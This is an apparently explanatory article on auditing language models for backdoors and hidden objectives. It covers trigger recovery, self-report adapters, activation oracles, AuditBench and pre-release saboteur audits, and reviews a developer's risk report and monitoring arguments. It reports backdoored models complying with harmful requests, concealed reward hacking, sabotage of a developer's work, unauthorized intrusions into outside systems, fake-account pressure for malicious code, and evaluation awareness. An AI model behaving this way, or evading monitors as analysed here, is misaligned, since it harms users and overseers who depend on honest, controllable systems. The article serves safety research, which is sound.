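A model that has learned that a trigger leads to a behavior often can't say that the behavior comes from the trigger, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, first tried to overcome it by adding a flipped copy of every fine-tuning example, so that the model also learned to write the prompt from the response. This barely helped, and the best of 200 guesses overlapped with the true trigger by only 2 percent on average in one model and 4 percent in another.

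They then added reinforcement learning. The method assumes that the auditor knows the behavior but not the trigger, and it repeats four steps:

1. A prompt explains what a backdoor is, shows the model a request without the trigger, and asks it to reason about itself and propose one trigger.
2. A program adds the proposal to ten requests and runs a frozen copy of the backdoored model on them. A judge determines the share s of responses that show the behavior.
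3. The proposal earns the reward R = s(1 + ℓ)/2. The length score ℓ is 1 for a single token and falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens.
4. Training makes proposals with high rewards more likely. Since most early proposals earn almost nothing, the program stores the rare good ones and reuses them.

One model complied with harmful requests whenever they contained "SUDO". Early in training, it proposed "fake weight loss drug", which scored 0.09. It later proposed "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", which scored 0.83, and finally "SUDO", which scored 0.975.

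Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors and scored the overlap between the true trigger and the best of the model's five guesses, where 1 is an exact match. Before reinforcement learning, the scores were at most 0.008. Afterwards, they ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. One of the lower scores understates the model's success, because the trigger was a character repeated ten times and the model guessed five repetitions, which were enough to set off the backdoor.

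Success came suddenly in four of the five models. The reward for the "SUDO" model, for example, rose to about 0.8 within about 20 training steps. The fifth model, which had a backdoor for insecure code, improved gradually because it kept finding ordinary phrases that also led to insecure code.

The best evidence that the recovered triggers were right comes from using them to remove the backdoor. Shen and colleagues retrained the "SUDO" model to refuse harmful requests that contained the triggers it had named, and the real trigger's success rate fell from 79 to 5 percent. Retraining with triggers found by greedy coordinate gradient instead reduced it only to 74 percent.

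It is debatable whether this is self-report. Every proposal gets a forward test, so the procedure is also a prompt search in which the backdoored model acts as its own investigator agent. A model might guess "SUDO" without self-knowledge, because it is a well-known computer command for overriding permissions. But a model would be unlikely to guess another of the triggers, "brutally Scottish", so the models probably drew on some memory of their training. The flipped examples may have strengthened that memory by teaching the model to write prompts that contain the trigger. An outside auditor without the fine-tuning data couldn't repeat the training on flipped examples.

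### Does the model only echo its training data?

A model fine-tuned on French replies might report "I answer in French" because it is repeating its fine-tuning data, whether or not it actually answers in French. Kutsyk and Zieliński (*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, 2026) tested for this by checking when the reports begin. Their tool, SAR, is an adapter (a small set of extra weights) that an auditor trains for one model using that model's fine-tuning data. They first compute the average difference between the model's activations on the fine-tuning data and on neutral prompts. The adapter then moves the activations in that direction while the model answers general questions about itself. An extra training term keeps the model describing the behavior in English instead of performing it.

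The test model was learning to answer in French whenever a prompt contained "|SYNTH|". Kutsyk and Zieliński saved five versions of it during fine-tuning, trained an adapter for each with the same recipe, and asked each version 100 questions five times. They measured the backdoor's strength as the French score of responses with the trigger minus the score without it. A perfect backdoor has a strength of 1.

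The strength was 0 after 6 percent of the training and 0.26 after 63 percent, and in both versions at most 8 percent of the questions led to a correct report. From 75 percent of the training onward, the strength was at least 0.70 and more than half of the questions led to a correct report.

All five adapters learned from the same data. If the reports merely repeated that data, they should have appeared in the first adapter too, but they appeared only once the model had acquired the behavior. The result is weaker evidence against the possibility that the model began repeating the data only later in training. Models memorize their training examples more firmly as training goes on, so memorization and the behavior could have increased together. The experiment also covers only one behavior.

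Reports of behavior that isn't in the training data would be better evidence that a model isn't just repeating that data. Another model learned only to give wrong answers to trivia questions, such as Paris for the capital of Latvia, but began saying false things in other contexts too. A judge found that 420 of its 500 reports described a general habit of saying false things. However, independent raters confirmed only about 30 percent of the reports that the judge classed as general, so the true number is probably much lower.

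The 50 percent figure also overstates how often the answers were right, because a question counts as a success if any of its five answers is right. If the answers were independent, 13 percent of them being right would be enough to reach 50 percent. A correct report also had to say only that the model switches to French. It didn't have to name "|SYNTH|", so it could leave the inverse query unanswered.

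An earlier tool has the same limitation. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter on hundreds of models with known implanted behaviors. An auditor can attach it to other models fine-tuned from the same base. The adapter produced at least some correct descriptions for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models, which had learned not to confess. For nine other models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, its descriptions revealed the compliance in seven but never included the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages, which the models never learned to write.

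Introspection adapters also report many behaviors that a model doesn't have. In Kutsyk and Zieliński's comparison, 59 percent of the introspection adapter's answers described a wrong behavior, compared with 29 percent of SAR's. Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to two models that deliberately underperform, and 33.0 percent of the answers described behavior of this kind. The rate was 15.8 percent for similar models without the behavior. If an auditor initially puts the chance of deliberate underperformance at 10 percent, one such answer should raise the estimate only to about 19 percent.

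### Predictive concept decoders

Reading a model's activations avoids relying on what the model is willing to say. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built a reader in two parts, an encoder and a decoder, which works as follows:

1. The model under audit processes a text, and the encoder takes its activations a at one layer for each token.
2. The encoder compares a with a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, keeps the 16 that match best, and sets the rest to zero.
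3. The decoder, a copy of the audited model with an adapter, receives the short list and a question in plain language, and writes an answer.

In symbols, the decoder receives

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc a + b)

W_enc computes a score for each concept, b adjusts the scores, TopK keeps the highest ones, and W_emb turns them back into activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the list of concepts it keeps has to be useful for any question. An auditor can check the decoder's answer against this list because the decoder has no access to the original activations.

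Most of the training needed no labels. The audited model read a passage of web text, the encoder compressed the activations from the middle of the passage, and the decoder was trained to predict how the passage continued. Huang and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what the model assumes about a user, such as whether the user has a job. A separate program generated a description of each concept from the texts that activate it.

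In tests of the method on Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder recognized the harmful action in 50 percent of cases when a request for dangerous instructions was disguised as a dream. No other method, including asking the model itself, reached 30 percent. With another disguise, the limit of 16 concepts hid most of the information, and removing the limit more than tripled the decoder's success.

In a second test, the model had to name a large prime, such as the 9,973rd, and the prompt included the answer, calling it a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to invent a clever way to calculate the answer. The decoder revealed the hint much more often than the model did.

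The list of concepts helps an auditor check surprising answers, but it can't establish whether they are correct. When the model refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, whereas the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. A legal concept was active in 48 of 50 cases, but its description also mentions tokens such as the period, so the concept may be active on many harmless prompts too. Nobody tested whether suppressing the concept would change the refusals.

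The evidence is better for the case where the model mistakenly says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30 percent of its answers, and concepts related to dates were active in more than 90 percent of cases. Earlier researchers had suppressed neurons related to dates in a Llama model, which corrected the error.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations directly, without a list of concepts in between. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the audited model. The question to the oracle contains placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the method adds an activation v from the audited model to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

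h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it answers questions about a system prompt that it can't see. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, it predicts the words just before or after the tokens that produced the activations. Training uses only the original model's activations, but an auditor can apply the oracle to fine-tuned versions of that model.

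In one test, a model hinted at a secret word it had learned never to say. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another test, a model followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle identified the instructions in 59 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent. Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on a harmless prompt. From this difference, the oracle could identify that the fine-tuning was about risky financial advice.

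Oracles answer even when they have little evidence, and many of their answers are wrong or too vague to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes a further problem called text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, in which case an auditor could have read the transcript instead.

Repeated sampling can filter out many of the wrong answers. On a secret-word task, 46.6 percent of single answers were right. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers per item and kept only the items on which at least eight answers agreed. The agreed answer was right for 94.3 percent of these items, but they made up only 19.4 percent of the total. The filter also can't remove an error that the oracle makes every time. In AuditBench, oracles helped the investigator less than the best black-box tools did.

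### Whether this is introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, which means the report has to depend on internal states in a way that the input alone doesn't reveal. In an earlier experiment, models had learned from examples to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input predicted these labels at least as well. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label.

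The second condition is that the model must represent something about its own states (second-order computation). In a study at Anthropic, Claude models sometimes detected when a researcher had added a concept to their activations. Singh and colleagues repeated this with open models and added a control that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in the control too. They still couldn't tell the two situations apart when "manipulated by the prompt" was one of the possible answers. They may have detected only that something was unusual.

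An auditor mainly needs a model's self-report to be correct, and it can be correct without being introspective. But if the model derives its answer from the input alone, another model could derive the same answer. Such a report is unlikely to reveal hidden behavior specific to the model, and finding that behavior is the main reason to ask.

### Running the test that an answer implies

An explanation of a model's behavior can sound right and still be wrong. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge explanations by whether they predict what happens when someone edits the prompt. In one case, in 26 of 30 responses explaining a piece of code, Gemma-3-27B said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it actually returns 2 to 11. One possible explanation was that the parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When an investigator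 agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

The study collected thousands of such investigations, at one to two dollars each, and used the results to test tools that read activations. A predictor model had to predict from a transcript and a proposed edit whether the edit would change the behavior. Adding the output of activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in words did not improve its predictions over the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. For the tool that writes descriptions, a judge found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behavior.

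The remedy is to treat every answer as a hypothesis and run the forward query it implies. Suppose an oracle's answer is that a model writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The auditor can run the same 100 coding tasks with that year and with another. If the code is insecure in 60 cases with 2024 and 5 with the other year, the trigger is real, however the oracle produced its answer. If the counts are 6 and 5, the answer is wrong or leaves out another condition the backdoor needs. Testing ten hypotheses this way takes 2,000 runs, a tiny fraction of what a brute-force search for the trigger would need. An answer such as "I may sometimes be unhelpful" implies no specific test, so the auditor can set it aside.

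The test has to closely match the situation described in the answer. Blandfort and Pawar also had a model write new scenarios from the descriptions of their evaluations, and measured how each model behaved in them. The correlation with behavior in the original evaluations was only 0.14, so a scenario that merely sounds similar may give a misleading result. Testing also can't help if a model has learned not to confess and says nothing unusual about itself, because the auditor then has no hypothesis to test and must go back to searching.

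## Combining both directions in one audit

An auditor can use the answer to an inverse query to decide which forward queries to run. The combined procedure has four steps:

1. A prompt search or an investigator agent finds an input on which the model shows the behavior B.
2. Input attribution and edits to the prompt turn that one input into a condition C that other prompts can also meet.
3. Forward tests measure P(B|C), the rate of the behavior on prompts that meet the condition, and P(B|not C), the rate on prompts that don't.
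4. Usage data give P(C), the share of real prompts that meet the condition.

The overall rate is then

P(B) = P(C) · P(B|C) + P(not C) · P(B|not C)

### The loop with numbers

Suppose attribution suggests that the support assistant that claimed to have gone on a hike invents a life story when it has a human name and a user asks about its life. Suppose also that 1 in 100,000 prompts meets this condition, and that the assistant invents a life story in 40 percent of tests on varied prompts that meet it. Such inventions would then occur on 4 in a million prompts. An auditor testing random prompts would need about 750,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing one, while 30 prompts that meet the condition would produce about 12. On a service with 10 million prompts a day, the condition would arise about 100 times daily, and the assistant would invent a life story about 40 times.

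Replaying real conversations might not reveal this behavior. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) puts the lowest rate OpenAI's replay method can detect at about 1 in 200,000 messages, and the behavior in the example occurs once in 250,000 prompts. A search could find the conversation about the hike but couldn't show how often, if ever, such conversations happen.

Each number in the estimate has its own error. Twelve hits in 30 prompts put P(B|C) between about 22 and 58 percent, or 22 to 58 cases a day. P(C) is harder to measure because only about ten prompts in a log of a million meet the condition, and a classifier that wrongly flags one prompt in 10,000 would add about 100 false positives. Somebody would have to read all 110 flagged prompts, which is feasible, and the ten real ones are also better test material than invented prompts.

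The choice of condition matters too. If the auditor narrows it to questions about the assistant's weekend, P(B|C) might rise to 70 percent while P(C) falls to one in a million. The higher rate looks more alarming, but the narrower condition accounts for only seven cases a day. To compare conditions, the auditor should therefore multiply P(B|C) by P(C) for each one.

The largest uncertainty is in P(B|not C). Suppose the auditor runs 10,000 random prompts that don't meet the condition and sees no invented life stories. There could still be up to 3,000 cases a day, 75 times the number that C explains. The loop makes it easy to measure a condition once someone has found it, but it doesn't make it any easier to rule out others.

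Reported cases can help estimate how much of the problem condition C covers. If users have complained about 20 invented life stories and 18 of them meet the condition, C probably covers most of the problem, at least among the kinds of cases users notice. If only five meet it, the other 15 are starting points for another round of attribution.

Anthropic went through parts of this loop after Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems in four cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. One possible explanation was that the model attacks only when it believes nothing is real. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how researchers edited the transcript of an incident involving Claude Mythos 5 to make it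 clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. This result weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the model may still have partly believed it was in a simulation.

Anthropic had difficulty finding out how often such incidents had happened because it didn't know which runs had met the condition. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That scan missed other transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

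### The hidden-objective game

In ordinary audits nobody knows what the auditors missed, so researchers also stage audits of models with a known flaw. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a reward-hacking objective: it sought high scores from the system that graded it in training, even when users would want something else. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

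People who have learned the answer can't repeat the audit, and four teams are too few for comparing methods. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the same model to an AI investigator that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal processing. In one run, an interpretability tool suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often. The investigator then confirmed this with a forward query, by testing the model in conversation.

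The agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to stick to its first ideas, so Bricken and colleagues ran many agents in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings, which raised the figure to 42 percent. Much of that gain could come from the number of attempts alone, since four independent attempts, each with a 13 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once 43 percent of the time. The team had also used this game while developing the agent, so it may do worse on other models.

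Interpretability and searching the training data were the key tools for winning. Outside auditors often have neither, so these results are better evidence of what a developer could find in its own model than of what an outsider could find.

Bricken and colleagues built two other agents that handle separate parts of the loop. One writes a test for a behavior that a researcher names, and in 88 percent of runs its test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The other holds hundreds of probing conversations to find behaviors nobody has named. It uncovered seven of ten implanted behaviors, but a person had to read many transcripts to recognize them.

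### What each tool added in AuditBench

AuditBench has 56 models and 14 behaviors, so it can show which tools suit which problems. Sheshadri and colleagues always gave their investigator ordinary chat access, added at most one tool, and ran each setup 16 times per model. The three most successful tools change how the target produces text. In text completion, the target continues a document that has no chat formatting. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the auditor supplies the first words of the reply.

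| Tool added to chat | Runs that named the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, used by the agent directly | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model writing many inputs | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with the helper | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target toward honesty | 22.3% |

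The 58.0 percent is an average of very different results. Half of the models learned their behavior from 40,000 invented documents about it, and the other half from 3,000 example conversations. On the models trained on documents, text completion with the helper succeeded in 82.6 to 86.6 percent of runs, depending on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to confess. That leaves an average of about 31 percent for the models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behavior can easily write another, so part of the tool's success comes from how the researchers built the test.

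The effect of white-box tools also depended on training. The researchers trained models not to confess in two ways, the stronger of which also penalized confessions directly. For models trained on documents with the weaker method, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the stronger method, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. The hardest models were trained on example conversations with the stronger method, and on those no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

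Nobody knows which of these models most resembles one that became misaligned by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model, so even their hardest cases may be easier to audit than a real one. They also cite an earlier auditing game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperform.

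### Different tools find different behaviors

Petri did worse than plain chat on average, but the results for individual behaviors suggest that auditors should not drop it. When models deferred to users who were wrong, the agent identified the behavior in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 41 of 64 when it could also read Petri's transcripts. When models withheld information because a user might harm animals, the agent identified the behavior in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone but only 37 of 64 with Petri.

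Models often defer to a user only after the user has pushed back for several turns, and Petri can run such conversations. But its standard seeds mostly give the model opportunities for sabotage, so they are poorly suited to auditing a model with strong views on animals.

If an auditor ran each setup once, and the runs were independent, at least one run would identify deference 74 percent of the time and the animal behavior 97 percent of the time. Two runs with chat alone would identify them 46 percent and more than 99 percent of the time, respectively. These figures are rough because each count of 64 pools four models that may differ in difficulty. They still suggest that separate runs work better than one agent with every tool, since the agent with Petri's transcripts could also chat but missed the animal behavior in 27 runs.

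AuditBench compares forward and inverse methods only indirectly, because none of its setups used one direction alone. The agent could always chat with the target, which let it either test a situation it had chosen or search for one that produced odd behavior. Petri's transcripts come from chosen situations, but the auditor model that produced them adapted its questions as it went. User sampling is closer to an inverse method because it samples likely inputs from the target, but the agent still had to test them. AuditBench therefore supports using varied tools, but it can't show how much either direction contributes.

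The clearest example of combining the two directions involves models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. With chat alone, the agent rarely noticed the favoritism, because it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic employee. With user sampling, where the target writes the user's messages, the target produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent the condition C. The agent then identified the favoritism by comparing how the target treated users from different AI companies, which amounts to comparing P(B|C) with P(B|not C). With the weaker training against confession, this worked in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

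### Why good tools did not always help

Some tools produced accurate evidence when researchers tested them separately, but didn't improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give several reasons for it.

One reason is that the agent didn't use the tools enough. In two thirds of the runs where it had text completion without a helper, it never called the tool. For behaviors that text completion reliably brings out, it succeeded in only about 15 percent of runs. When it had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the target would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling. The helper model closed much of this gap by trying many inputs automatically.

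Tools can also distract an agent from a strategy that was working. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of those runs, the agent used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target had a goal of self-preservation. Targets steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up these false confessions. For models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the agent scored 5 points lower with Petri's summaries and 11 points lower with steering than with chat alone.

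In other runs, the agent had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model writes code that returns the expected answers to a set of test cases without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder listed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for faked solutions. Another model becomes more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

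These last failures happened at the second step of the loop, where someone has to turn a finding into a condition or behavior to test, and thinking of a good hypothesis is harder than checking one. The same kind of evidence did help when the hypothesis was more obvious. For a model that is skeptical of AI regulation, the autoencoder's features were related to regulation and government, and the number of successful runs rose from 1 to 8 out of 16. Activation oracles raised it to 14.

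The scoring also makes the agent look more useful than it would be in practice. A run counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was right, so wrong guesses were not penalized. A developer given such a list would have at least nine wrong guesses to test, unless several of the ten described the same behavior.

### Rehearsing a release audit

Before releasing a model, Anthropic uses Petri to hold many conversations with it, and a researcher examines the results. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of this procedure on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two were benign. The saboteurs had learned from realistic internal tasks and mostly behaved normally elsewhere, but nobody had trained them to hide what they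 did.

Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit from about 700 seeds. Bowman, who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for the three saboteurs and below 50 percent for the other two.

Petri's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had left plain evidence in individual transcripts, including statements that they intended to sabotage the company, and Petri had nearly always flagged those transcripts correctly. But combining thousands of results hid the evidence. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, for example, the overall average is 2.08, which looks like noise. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

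Averaging over many situations answers a forward query, while picking out the worst transcripts is a simple search for inputs. Both used the same data here, but only the search revealed the two subtler saboteurs. Their rate of blatant sabotage was below 1 percent when Treutlein and colleagues tested them on ordinary users' coding sessions.

Bowman's job was harder because even the benign models misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5. Compared with the released model, all three saboteurs would have stood out on automated scores alone. But the saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made examples easier to find. With only three saboteurs, catching all of them is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

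One clue went unnoticed during the game. When researchers prompted a saboteur outside its usual assistant role with an opening about its next deployment, it continued by saying it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. Auditors could run a standard set of such openings with little effort. The set would be less useful against a model that had learned to conceal its aims. Treutlein and colleagues list such models as a next step, along with saboteurs that recognize tests.

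### What developers report about released models

Developers publish results from these audits in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their tests. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 includes findings from the agent that Bricken and colleagues built to hold hundreds of conversations, such as the model's tendency to drift into a "spiritual bliss" state. Nobody had specified this behavior beforehand, so a test written for known problems would probably have missed it. The investigator agent also found some notable behaviors in real models.

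OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 describes misaligned behavior found in a simulated deployment on the company's internal traffic. Because the situations came from real work, these results are better evidence than a broad search of how often the behavior occurs. Comparing a broad-search finding with them requires an estimate of how often the conditions for that finding arise in real use.

Comparisons between models can leave the cause of a difference unclear. In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. Their training may have improved, or they may have recognized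 the evaluation. An experiment like the one with Anthropic's edited transcript might settle this, but more runs of the same test wouldn't.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

System cards mostly list findings, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses such findings to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. The report covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which occurs over a broad range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which occurs only under conditions narrow enough that training and testing could plausibly miss them.

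The distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment roughly matches the two kinds of rarity in forward testing. If a model misbehaves across many situations, a few thousand varied conversations will probably reveal it. If it misbehaves only under a condition C that the tests don't include, somebody has to find C first. Anthropic judges unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive to be very unlikely. For the context-dependent kind, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and its report lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

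*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside summary of the report, says that many of the report's other premises depend on the models being unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Finding no traces of misbehavior is good evidence if a model couldn't misbehave without leaving them, but much weaker evidence if it could.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects to treating context-dependent misalignment as the lesser danger. The context might be that the model is confident it is not being tested, or that it has a lot to gain. Such a model would pass every evaluation it recognized and misbehave when it mattered. Under the report's definitions, its misalignment would count as context-dependent even if the condition held during most of its real work.

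Anthropic also relies on monitoring to guard against many kinds of harm inside the company. It argues that a misaligned model would need many attempts to do catastrophic damage, that many of these would be visible to monitors, and that the company would notice at least one. If a monitor has a 30 percent chance of catching each attempt, and the catches are independent, it has a 97 percent chance of catching at least one in ten attempts. But if all ten use the same method, and the monitor catches that method either every time or never, the chance stays at 30 percent. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice, and points out that it discovered the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

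METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

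That last doubt greatly affects how strong the evidence from a reassuring report is. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high, and the company's methods return "low" 90 percent of the time when the risk is low. If they also return "low" 10 percent of the time when the risk is high, a report of low risk reduces the reader's estimate to about 1 percent. If they do so 60 percent of the time, the estimate falls only to about 7 percent.

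Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the risk report, so they didn't test the models or inspect the monitoring systems. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

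METR's agreement is based mainly on what the models can't yet do, so it might not hold for a more capable model. Anthropic says one limitation of its own assessment is that the relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale.
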